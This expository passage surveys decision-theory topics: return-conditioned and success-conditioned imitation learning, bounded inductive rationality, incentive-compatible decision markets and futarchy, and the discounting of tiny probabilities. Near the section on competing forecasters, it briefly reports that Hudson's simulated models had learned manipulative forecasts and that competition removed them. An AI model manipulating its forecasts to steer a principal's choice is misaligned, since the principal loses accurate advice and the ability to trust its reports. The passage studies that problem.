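P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

An exact version never picks an action missing from the record, because P(a | s) is zero for that action. But the denominator now contains the probability of the return, so if someone asks for a return that never occurred, the formula gives 0/0 and the network has to extrapolate.

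Asking a network for a return that occurred only rarely can make it choose a gamble that got lucky over one that is better on average. Suppose gamble A pays 10 with 90% probability and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 9 on average. Gamble B pays 100 once in a thousand plays and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.1. The record contains 5,000 plays of each, including about five wins of 100. If someone asks for 10, the network chooses A. If someone asks for 100, it chooses B, and more data would only strengthen that choice, because every win of 100 came from playing B.

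A network can also miss a modest target. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the recorded data contains three actions equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third never gives exactly 1. Among the episodes with a reward of 1, two-thirds used the first action and one-third used the second. A network that imitates those episodes gets 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average, although its target was 1 and the first action would have reached it every time.

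Paster and colleagues prove that such a network can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. Gamble B fails this condition because it always wins in the episodes that returned 100. To fix this, they group episodes by what the agent did rather than how lucky it was, and the network learns from each group's average return. In the two-gamble example, the groups would have averages of 9 and 0.1, and a request for 9 would lead the network to choose A.

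They compared the three approaches on tasks where the best possible average is 1:

| Task | Asking for a return | Conservative Q-learning | Asking for a group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

Each figure is the best result for that method, averaged over three training runs. Asking for a return failed badly only in the gambling task, which was designed to expose the problem. In Connect Four, it beat conservative Q-learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may also reflect a weak opponent.

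Asking for a return does work under some conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a result by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that requires an almost deterministic environment, data that cover expert behaviour, and returns that each correspond to one best action. Their proof, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), allows for a loss that includes the term εH², where ε is the probability of an unexpected outcome at each step and H is the number of steps. If ε is 0.001 and the reward is at most 1 per step, then over 100 steps this term is 10, out of a highest possible return of 100. Over 1,000 steps it is 1,000, which equals the highest possible return, so the bound no longer rules out any loss.

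### Imitating success

Some programs condition on success instead of a particular return. They imitate the actions in successful episodes and discard the other episodes. Developers also train language models this way, on answers that turned out to be correct or that people liked. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of this kind never lowers the success rate, even if chance affects the outcome. An action's new probability is its old probability multiplied by its success rate and divided by the overall success rate, so actions that succeed more often than average become more common.

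Imitating successes can improve results very little. In one of Russo's examples, a program chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, achieving only 1% of the possible gain.

Imitating past successes makes a rare action common only slowly, and it never raises a probability of zero. If the driver takes the pass once in a million trips and always succeeds there, but succeeds only half the time on the main road, one round of imitating her successes raises the probability of the pass to about two in a million. She would need about 20 rounds to take both roads equally often. Russo shows that the method in effect limits how far the policy can move from past behaviour, and that the limit is especially strict for rare actions.

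The guarantee requires that "success" match what the agent wants. Russo tests a common substitute, which counts an episode as successful if its reward exceeds a threshold. In his example, one of 100 slot machines reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable machine succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitation favours the reliable machine. With a threshold of 0.99, those rates fall to about 1.5% and 6%, so imitation favours the volatile machines. A moderately high threshold speeds up improvement, but a very high one again makes imitation favour actions that succeed by luck.

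### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops the requirement that an agent have a value for every option. The agent faces an endless series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 each time. The theory does not define rewards for the options the agent did not choose.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can evaluate within a certain time. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends one option and promises a reward for it. The agent also chooses an option and estimates its reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

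1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often by following its recommendation. In these tests, the hypothesis must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent takes the recommended action, and the bidder receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so it can always save up for another test.

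Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the five pays 0.5 and the ten pays 1. One hypothesis recommends the five and promises 0.5, while another recommends the ten and promises 1. Once the second has saved slightly more than 0.5, it wins the auction, receives 1 and can afford to bid 1 from then on, so the agent takes the ten every time. The rich trader in Garrabrant's market kept the agent on the five with false claims about the ten, which it never had to pay for. In the auction, a hypothesis can make promises only about the option it recommends. To outbid the hypothesis that recommends the ten, one that recommends the five would have to promise more than the five pays, and it would lose money each time it won.

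If one option demonstrably pays at least a certain amount in each decision, the agent eventually averages at least that amount. If an option's payoff is random, or too hard for the agent to predict, the agent eventually averages at least the option's mean payoff. Suppose the agent can either take a fixed payment or make a bet that pays 1 or 0 depending on a distant binary digit of pi. If it can't predict such digits better than chance, it learns to bet when the fixed payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is higher. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because doing so yields the payoff predicted by the hypothesis that recommends it.

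The theory does not use regret, the difference between the agent's reward and what the best option would have given, to measure how well the agent does. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the rewards depend on how likely the agent is to choose the first of two options. If it always chooses the first, it gets 0.75 but could have had 1 from the second. If it always chooses the second, it gets 0.25 and its regret is zero. Minimising regret would therefore reduce the agent's reward by two-thirds.

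These guarantees hold only in the limit. In one allowance scheme the paper suggests, the ith hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. If the only hypothesis that recommends the ten is tenth, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate 0.5. Another scheme could be faster, but the theory gives no bound on the number of rounds.

The theory also puts few limits on how two such agents will treat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate or to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that almost any outcome is possible if it gives each player more than she could guarantee on her own.

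The theory also doesn't protect an agent from traps. The agent doesn't need to explore at random, but it must keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, even if the test requires an irreversible action. The theory covers only the reward in the current round, so it doesn't account for damage to later rounds. After such a disaster, the agent could still meet both conditions, because they concern only the rewards of the options that remain.

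## Can forecasters be rewarded for accuracy about untaken actions?

A project manager has to hire one of two developers, A and B, and wants the one more likely to finish on time. She knows little about either, but her colleagues know more, so she could ask them for forecasts and pay them for accuracy. However, she can only check the forecast about the developer she hires, because she will never find out how the other would have done.

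### Betting on every option

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for such choices in 1999. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a decision market as a set of conditional markets, one for each action, and a decision rule that turns their forecasts into a choice. Here, people bet in one market on whether A would finish on time if hired, and in the other on whether B would. The manager hires the developer with the better forecast, cancels the bets on the other developer and returns the stakes. Conditional bets in a logical inductor work the same way.

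In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues use this example to show how an expert can gain by lying. The markets give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes that A's chance is 70%. Suppose the manager pays $1,000 for each unit by which someone reduces a forecast's squared error. Moving A's forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 then earns the expert $70 if A finishes on time and costs him $130 if A is late. By his own estimate, he gains 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 130 = $10 on average if the manager hires A.

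If he is honest, she hires B, cancels the bets on A and pays him nothing. But if he pushes B's forecast below 70%, she hires A, and he can expect his $10. The lie about B costs him nothing because she cancels that market. The manager ends up with a developer who has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of one with an 80% chance.

An expert who can't influence the choice has no reason to lie about A, but also no reason to be accurate. If the manager is going to hire B anyway, any time the expert spends studying A is wasted.

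### An expert who prefers predictable outcomes

A scoring rule is a formula for paying forecasters. It is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect the highest payment only by reporting exactly what she believes. One such rule uses squared error, and another pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both work well when the forecast doesn't influence events.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that proper scoring rules can fail to reward honesty when someone acts on the forecast, even with a single expert. In their example, which Hudson repeats in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), one action succeeds 50% of the time, another succeeds 25% of the time, and the expert receives a logarithmic score. If he reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes the first action and his expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If he reports the second honestly but claims that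 the first succeeds only 20% of the time, she takes the second, which is worse for her but easier to predict, and his expected score rises to 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule removes this problem if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify how good each outcome is. According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm also found that a suitable rule can make a single expert reveal the best action. But they proved that no rule gives successive experts in a decision market a reason to be honest if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

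In 2011 Chen and colleagues extended this to every decision rule that can give some action a probability of zero. Suppose the manager is certain to reject A. Two experts agree about B, but one thinks A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and the other thinks 20%. An expert's payment can depend only on his report and on how B performs. Since the two agree about B, any given report has the same expected payment for both, so no payment rule can make honesty the only best choice for each of them.

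The theorem assumes that forecasters know how their reports will affect the choice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an exception in which forecasters report simultaneously, without seeing one another's reports. Each forecaster is then unsure which action will be chosen, so she assigns every action a positive probability, even if the decision rule is deterministic.

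### Dividing the payment by the probability

Chen and colleagues also show how to restore honesty when every action has a positive probability. The decision maker announces a rule that leaves some chance of each action, draws one at random, and divides the forecaster's usual score by the probability of the action drawn:

payment = s(forecast for a, outcome) / P(A=a)

In the expected payment, the score for each action is both multiplied and divided by the action's probability, so the probability cancels. The forecaster can expect to earn the same as if the manager could try every action and score every forecast.

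Suppose the manager hires B with a probability of 0.999 and A with a probability of 0.001, and multiplies payments for forecasts about A by 1,000, the inverse of A's probability. If she hires A, the expert's correction earns him $70,000 if A finishes on time and costs him $130,000 if A is late. His expected gain is 0.001 × (0.7 × 70,000 − 0.3 × 130,000) = $10, as it would be at any other probability. Lying about B to make her more likely to hire A therefore no longer raises his expected gain from A. The lie also now loses him money on B. If he lowers B's forecast from 80% to 69%, he expects to lose 1,000 × 0.11² = $12.10.

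Rare sampling also creates financial risk for the expert. In 999 cases out of 1,000, he earns nothing for his work on A, and his payment averages $10 with a standard deviation of about $2,900. The theorem assumes he doesn't mind this risk. He would also need $130,000 to cover a possible loss, and Chen and colleagues list large upfront costs among the drawbacks of their scheme.

The manager's budget also limits how small the probability of an action can be. Chen and colleagues calculate the minimum probability by dividing the largest payment she might owe on the action, before scaling, by her budget. If that payment is $70, she can hire A with a probability as low as 1% on a budget of $7,000, or 0.1% on a budget of $70,000. If a rule lets the probability come arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what she might owe. If the minimum probabilities for all the actions add up to more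 than 1, she can't afford any suitable rule. Otherwise she can give all the remaining probability to the action that looks best.

She must then carry out whatever action she draws. Hiring A one time in a hundred lowers the average chance of finishing on time by only a tenth of a percentage point. But if a rejected option would lose the firm a billion dollars, taking it with a probability of 0.001 costs a million dollars on average each time she runs the market. This is forced exploration, and it has the same weakness when some actions are traps. Chen and colleagues concede that hiring the slower developer on purpose is "simply not credible behavior". If experts doubt that the manager would do it, the incentive to be accurate disappears. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities they give to each action, and that training a machine on very rare actions takes enormous amounts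 of data.

A manager can avoid the lottery if she can check some result for every option. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of observable proxies for the consequences. For example, she could give both developers the same short test, pay people for predicting both results accurately, and always hire the better candidate. The forecasts would help her only as far as the test predicts performance on the project. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) scores recommendations against an outcome that doesn't depend on whether anyone follows them. This would work for advice about umbrellas, because the walker sees whether it rains even if she ignores the advice, but it can't work for hiring, where the outcome depends on whom the manager hires.

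### The futarchy dispute

Hanson has proposed governing by decision markets, a system he calls futarchy. Voters would decide which outcomes they value, and betting markets would determine which policies are most likely to produce them. In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that this can't work as claimed, because cancelling bets changes what people should pay. A price then reflects how things tend to turn out when a decision is made, not what the decision would cause. This is the difference between conditioning on an action and intervening on it. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces the point to a 2015 toy example by Anders_H and to Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 observation that futarchy implements EDT.

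Dynomight's test case involves two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People trade shares in each coin, and a day before trading ends, they learn which way coin B always lands. When trading ends, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and its shares pay $1 if it lands heads. Holders of shares in the other coin get their money back.

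Coin A is slightly more likely than coin B to land heads, but before the announcement a share in B is worth far more. If the announcement is that B always lands heads, B's price rises, B wins the contest and the share pays $1. If it is that B always lands tails, B's price collapses, A wins and the buyer gets a refund. Someone who buys a share in B for 90 cents therefore either makes 10 cents or breaks even.

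Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, set up this market. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed B to 90%, and B stayed far ahead of A even after another user created extra markets meant to correct the gap. This confirmed Dynomight's prediction about prices, but those prices would not have led to a bad choice, because the choice came after the announcement, when the prices were accurate. Choosing B if it always lands heads, and A otherwise, gives heads 59% + 41% × 60% = 83.6% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing A.

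Dynomight then described a version in which the prices can be wrong when the decision is made. Each day, someone draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market ends at once. If it is 2, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. Otherwise nothing happens. The market is therefore equally likely to end before or after the announcement. If B is ahead until the announcement, the probability that it is flipped is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and the probability that it is flipped and lands heads is 0.59. A fair price for B is therefore 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents, so if the market ends early, the worse coin is flipped. In this example the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be larger. A trick coin with just a 45% chance of always landing heads would have a fair price of 62 cents and still beat coin A.

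Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices in both cases are greatly biased. He says the bias arises when new information appears after people set the prices and someone then uses it to decide. He calls this decision selection bias, which he had discussed in a 1999 talk and two 2006 papers. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade and to announce clearly when a decision is imminent. If the timing is uncertain, as in Dynomight's second case, he would hold a market just before each possible decision, with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the options. No news can then arrive between the price and the choice, so a share in B is worth 59 cents.

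The bias can also arise when a board knows more than the traders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, it is worth 120 if the board keeps the chief executive and 90 if it dismisses him. In the second, it is worth 60 if the board keeps him and 100 if it dismisses him. Dismissing him is better on average, by 95 to 90. But if traders expect the board to know the situation and choose correctly, they price the company at 120 if he stays and 100 if he goes, which makes keeping him look better. Hanson discusses a similar case in *Decision Selection Bias*, which he says he designed as a worst case. He varies how the two values are correlated and concludes from his diagrams that the problem is "rare overall", but the diagrams don't show how often it would occur in real companies or governments.

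He also considers making some decisions at random. Someone could roll two dice and, on a double one, flip a coin to decide whether to change policy. The relevant prices would be those that apply only in that case. This removes the bias, but each bet has only a 1 in 72 chance of counting. If a trader can buy a share for 50 cents that she believes is worth 80, her expected profit is about 0.4 cents (30/72). If the decision is a year away, she could earn 2 cents by leaving the 50 cents in a savings account at 4%, so she has no reason to correct even this large error.

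Hanson's less demanding suggestion is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the system would otherwise adopt. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates for adopted changes could still be biased. A commenter asks whether the bets would also need to be conditional on the decision being random. They probably would, because otherwise the random rejections could be far outnumbered by ordinary ones.

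The Manifold newsletter mostly sides with Hanson. It grants that Dynomight's market was flawed but considers the set-up artificial, since real traders rarely know exact odds or expect a decisive announcement just before the choice. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a problem that democracies have to guard against but that doesn't discredit them. It also reports that a decision market beat a human player 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors, but doesn't treat this as a serious test. A series that close could easily be luck.

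Hanson deals well with the problem of late information, at least where a decision maker can control the timing and isn't hiding anything. But his timing rules don't solve the problem that Chen and colleagues raised. If the decision maker always picks the option with the best price, the market still cancels the bets on every other option, so an expert can still profit by understating B's prospects to get A hired. A false price can also survive on an option that everyone expects to be rejected, as it did in Garrabrant's market with the rich trader.

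### Paying the expert in shares

The manager may not need a forecast for every option. She could instead ask an expert whom to hire and give him a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments make an expert recommend the best action and honestly predict how well it will go, if the decision maker always follows the recommendation.

Suppose each share pays $1 if the project finishes on time. The manager offers 99 shares, at prices of 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to 99 cents, and the prices are the same whichever developer the expert recommends. The expert believes A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. If he recommends B, he buys every share that costs less than 80 cents and expects a profit of $31.60. If he recommends A, he buys only those under 70 cents and expects $24.15. So he recommends B, and the manager can infer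 from the number of shares he buys that he puts B's chance at about 80%. She hires B without having to draw lots.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that all suitable payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in this way. They also prove that, for the recommended action, such payments can strictly reward him only for accuracy about its expected utility. If the manager also paid him for predicting exactly how late the project would be, he might recommend a developer who is reliably three weeks late, because that is easy to predict.

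The method gets good advice by giving up on forecasts about untaken actions. The manager learns that the expert thinks A is no better than B, but not whether his forecast for A is 79% or 5%. The auction in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* works the same way, since each hypothesis promises a reward only for the action it recommends. With several experts, the manager must also forbid short-selling, because an expert who can profit when the project goes badly has a reason to recommend a bad developer.

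Hudson objects that the principal has to specify her utility function, which is often hard. It isn't hard for a single project with a deadline, but a government choosing a policy might struggle to put a number on every outcome. The method can also fail if the outcome changes what she values or prevents her from reporting it honestly. And she may want the detailed forecast for its own sake.

### Making forecasters compete

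Hudson instead proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster receives their own score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so these differences always sum to zero. The principal compares the most favourable forecast given for each action and takes the action with the best one.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, a single expert lied to get the principal to choose the action that was easier to predict. With two experts, an easier action raises both scores equally, so neither gains from the switch. Suppose one expert again claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, while the other honestly says 50%. The principal uses the more favourable forecast and takes the first action anyway. The liar's expected score is −0.92 and the honest expert's is −0.69, so after each has the other's score subtracted, the liar expects to lose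 0.22 and the honest expert to gain 0.22. Exaggerating the second action's chances also fails, because the principal then takes that action and exposes the exaggeration.

Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only his own report, the principal takes the action that is truly best for her, and every forecast for that action is honest. The principal doesn't have to randomise or put a number on each outcome. Hudson also trained models in a simple simulated environment and found that competition made their forecasts more accurate, led to better choices for the principal, and could remove manipulative behaviour the models had already learned.

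The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but people usually consult several experts because the experts know different things. The proof also guarantees much less about the untaken action. A forecaster loses nothing by misjudging that action slightly, because his rival can profit only from a very inaccurate forecast. Suppose one expert says that the second action succeeds 1% of the time, when the truth is 25%. His rival can claim 51%, get the principal to take that action, and win, because the logarithmic rule penalizes 51% less than 1%. But if the first expert says 10%, the rival would lose by claiming 51%. In this example, the rival can't profit from any forecast between about 8% and 50%.

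Hudson has a stricter version that rewards exact honesty about every action. The principal takes the action that looks best if the forecasters agree about every action, and otherwise takes one they disagree about. If the forecasters all know the truth, they have to report it, and the principal never has to take a bad action. But if two engineers agree about everything except whether a reactor test has a 98% or a 99% chance of causing a meltdown, the principal has to run the test.

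## When may very unlikely circumstances be left out?

The driver who compares the pass with the main road thinks about ice, but probably not about a rockfall, a brake failure or a deer on the road. She couldn't consider everything. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that 50 independent yes-or-no questions have 2⁵⁰ combinations of answers, or about 10¹⁵. An agent has to leave out most of these combinations, and the least likely ones seem the safest to omit.

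### How large the error can be

Let d be the total probability, given action a, of the circumstances the agent leaves out. Let m be the average utility of a over the circumstances it keeps, and n the average over those it drops. The correct value is

E[U | A=a] = (1 − d)·m + d·n

The agent's estimate is m, so its error is d·(m − n). Both m and n lie between the worst and best possible utilities, so the error is at most dR, where R is the difference between those two utilities.

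When the agent compares two actions, it might overrate one by dR and underrate the other by dR. Its ranking is therefore sure to be correct only if its estimates differ by more than 2dR.

Suppose the worst accident has a utility of about −10⁶, so that R is about 10⁶, and the driver has left out circumstances with a total probability of 10⁻⁶ on each road. Then 2dR is about 2. If she values the pass at 10 and the main road at 5, the pass is better, because the gap of 5 is larger than 2dR. If she values them at 5.5 and 5, the gap is too small to show which road is better, because a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on the pass would lower its value to about 4.5.

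An agent can use the bound to decide when to stop thinking. It starts with the most likely circumstances, adds up their probabilities, and stops once the remaining probability is below the gap divided by 2R. With a gap of 0.5 and an R of 10⁶, it has to continue until less than 0.00000025 is left. If R is 100, it can stop when less than 0.0025 is left. Schwarz describes artificial systems that make a similar choice about how precisely to calculate, and spend more effort when a lot is at stake.

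The bound is often stricter than necessary. A meteorite that would kill the driver on either road lowers both values equally, so she can ignore it however bad it is. Only circumstances that affect the actions differently can change the ranking.

In other cases the bound does not justify leaving the circumstances out. If an action is very unlikely, d can be large even when the circumstances are rare overall, as with the cosmic ray. If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome could be, R is infinite and no positive d is small enough.

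### From shortcut to principle

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) defines a de minimis risk as one so small that an agent may legitimately ignore it, and he contrasts two reasons for ignoring small risks. Ignoring them may be a shortcut, which is justified as long as it usually leads to the choice that a full calculation would recommend. Or it may be a principle of rational choice, which would apply even to an agent with unlimited time. The principle makes a difference only when counting the risk would reverse the choice, which is also when the shortcut would fail.

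In one of Smith's examples, a stranger demands his wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if he refuses. Smith doesn't believe the threat, but he can't rule it out. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true and the war would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet causes several deaths in expectation. A lower probability would reduce that number, but the stranger could offset the reduction by threatening something worse. The case is a variant of Pascal's mugging.

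*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) also draws on the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. If utility is proportional to money, an expected utility maximiser would give up everything it owns to play once, and would very probably end up poor. Monton concludes that agents should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, he calls this Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it for the St. Petersburg game in 1714.

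In Smith's formal version, the agent drops every outcome whose probability given the action is below a threshold t, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then calculates expected utility. This removes nuclear war from the calculation, so Smith can keep his wallet. Smith claims only that an agent may ignore such risks, whereas Monton holds that it must ignore them.

Nobody has found a principled way to set the threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Monton's threshold is close to the chance of 50 tails in a row, or about one in a quadrillion, and he regards the choice as subjective. Smith treats the threshold as another input to the decision, and our judgements about particular cases can help set it.

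### A thousand small risks

Even with an agreed threshold, whether a circumstance may be left out depends on how finely the agent divides up what might happen. Suppose a mountain road has a thousand bends, and a driver has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash at each. With a threshold of one in 100,000, she may ignore every bend. But her chance of a fatal crash somewhere on the road is about one in a thousand, well above the threshold. If death has a utility of −10⁶, she has left out an expected loss of about 1,000.

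Smith gives a similar example about drilling into a wall. One house in 10,000 in the area has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both kinds are equally harmful. Suppose the householder may ignore possibilities with a probability below 1 in 15,000. If he lists blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he may ignore both and drill. If he lists them together as "asbestos", the probability is 1 in 10,000, so he cannot ignore it and might have to stop. Ordinary expected utility gives the same answer under both descriptions. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that anyone who ignores improbable states cannot avoid this dependence on how the states are divided.

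The rule can even discard every possible outcome. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is a million, the average payoff is about $500,000, and the player can lose at most $1. But each payoff has a probability of just under one in a million, so a threshold of one in 100,000 removes them all. No outcomes are left to average, so the value of playing is 0/0, which is undefined. Pruss concludes that the rule should be amended rather than abandoned.

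### Ways to repair the rule

One repair is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome, rather than whenever its probability is below a fixed threshold. In Pruss's game all the amounts are equally likely, so the agent ignores none of them. But Smith notes that if the agent describes a situation finely enough to make all its outcomes about equally likely, it will never ignore any of them.

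Another option is to merge all outcomes that the agent values equally before applying the threshold. This works for the asbestos and for the thousand bends, if all the crashes are equally bad. It doesn't help with Pruss's game, where every amount has a different value. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* raises the same difficulty for the risk of human extinction. Every second could add a little value to the world, so each outcome might still be too unlikely to count after merging.

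That post favours tail discounting as an answer to the problem of description. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at either end, up to a tiny total probability. On the road with a thousand bends, an agent with a threshold of one in 100,000 would ignore only about 1% of the risk of death. In Pruss's game, it would ignore a few of the smallest and largest payoffs, which would barely change the average.

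But under tail discounting, whether an outcome counts depends on what else could happen. A driver may ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of a broken leg if nothing worse could happen. If she also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the broken leg counts, because it is no longer among the worst outcomes.

A different reply keeps the threshold but applies it to a whole series of actions rather than to each one. Suppose that leaving off a seatbelt adds a one-in-ten-million risk of death to each trip. That may be negligible for one trip, but over 50,000 trips the risk comes to about 0.5%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests judging seatbelt use by its effect on this overall risk. In *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues similarly that many people together may have a non-negligible chance of preventing extinction even if each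 alone does not. This is a sensible way to think about seatbelts, but the agent still has to decide which trips or which people to group together, which raises the problem of description again.

Smith's own solution is to leave out abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. He calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a short drive to the pharmacy kills someone, for example, the brakes must have failed or somebody must have run into the road. Suppose instead that an innocent person dies if one marked ticket is drawn in a lottery. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely than the drive to kill anyone, but drawing the marked ticket needs no special explanation. Smith thinks we may ignore the risk of the drive but never that of the lottery.

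Smith gives outcomes whole-number degrees of abnormality, starting from 0 for the most normal, and lets the agent ignore those above a threshold. "X or Y" has the same degree as X or Y, whichever is lower. So if "asbestos" is normal enough to count, at least one of "blue asbestos" and "brown asbestos" must count too. Describing outcomes more finely can still change the result, but Smith proves that it stops doing so beyond some point. Probabilities still determine the weights of the remaining outcomes.

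A drawback of Smith's theory is that abnormal risks don't add up. Smith considers a damaged building whose roof stands on 20 tested supports and collapses if any of them fails. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is 18%. But a collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support, so the theory may allow someone to move in without considering the risk of collapse. Smith leaves this problem open, and the problem makes his theory a poor guide to approximating expected utility, because an agent could ignore a large probability.

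### Can someone exploit an agent that discounts?

Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that discounting very small probabilities violates two standard axioms of rational choice, Independence and Continuity, and that others can exploit an agent that discounts them.

Independence requires that an agent that prefers one option to another keeps that preference when it would receive either option only with the same given probability. An agent that ignores chances below one in a million can violate this. It prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000,000, worth 1,000, to a certain 10. But suppose it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving the option it chooses, and otherwise gets nothing. The chance of the million drops to one in ten million, which the agent ignores. The chance of the 10 is 1 in 10,000, which the agent still counts, so it values that option at 0.001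 and now prefers it.

A trader can exploit the reversal. Before the draw, the agent holds the chance of the million, and the trader charges it 0.0005 to exchange this for the 10. If the draw fails, the agent has lost its fee. If the draw succeeds, the agent will pay, say, 1 to get the chance of the million back. Either way, it ends up where it would have been without trading, minus the fees. This simple scheme works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead, because one that foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first. Tail discounting doesn't prevent the loss, since the million is the best outcome and falls in the tail.

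Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, a mixture that almost certainly gives X and otherwise gives Z should still be better than Y. An agent that ignores chances below one in a million violates this condition. Let X be a chance of exactly one in a million of winning a billion, Y a certain gain of 1, and Z nothing. The agent values X at 1,000, so it prefers X to Y. But mixing in any chance of Z lowers the chance of winning below one in a million, so the agent ignores that chance and prefers Y.

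Discounting can also make an agent value a gamble less after it improves. Suppose an agent ignores payoffs with a probability below 3%. A gamble draws a random whole number from 1 to 100 and pays 10 for 1 to 50, 1,000 for 51, and nothing otherwise. The agent ignores the 1,000 and values the gamble at 50/99 × 10, or about 5.05. If the payoff for the number 50 rises from 10 to 1,000, the probability of winning 1,000 is still only 2%. The agent now ignores both numbers and values the gamble at 49/98 × 10 = 5. It considers the new gamble worse even though the new gamble pays at least as much for every number.

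These are serious faults in a principle of rationality, but expected utility with unlimited utilities has a serious fault too. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must accept one of three unattractive consequences. Suppose someone is certain to receive a benefit and can repeatedly make it ten times as large by lowering its probability by 1%. After 1,375 such trades, she has about a one-in-a-million chance of an unimaginably large benefit. If she accepts every trade and prefers the result to her starting point, she is reckless. If she refuses one of the trades however large the benefit becomes, she is timid. If she likes each trade but prefers the starting point to the result, her preferences are circular. An agent that discounts is timid at the trade that lowers the probability below its threshold.

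Someone who discounts very unlikely outcomes needs a way to recognise lotteries such as Pruss's, in which no outcome should be ignored. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any way of doing this either leads to circular preferences or gives some tiny chances of huge payoffs as much influence as expected utility does.

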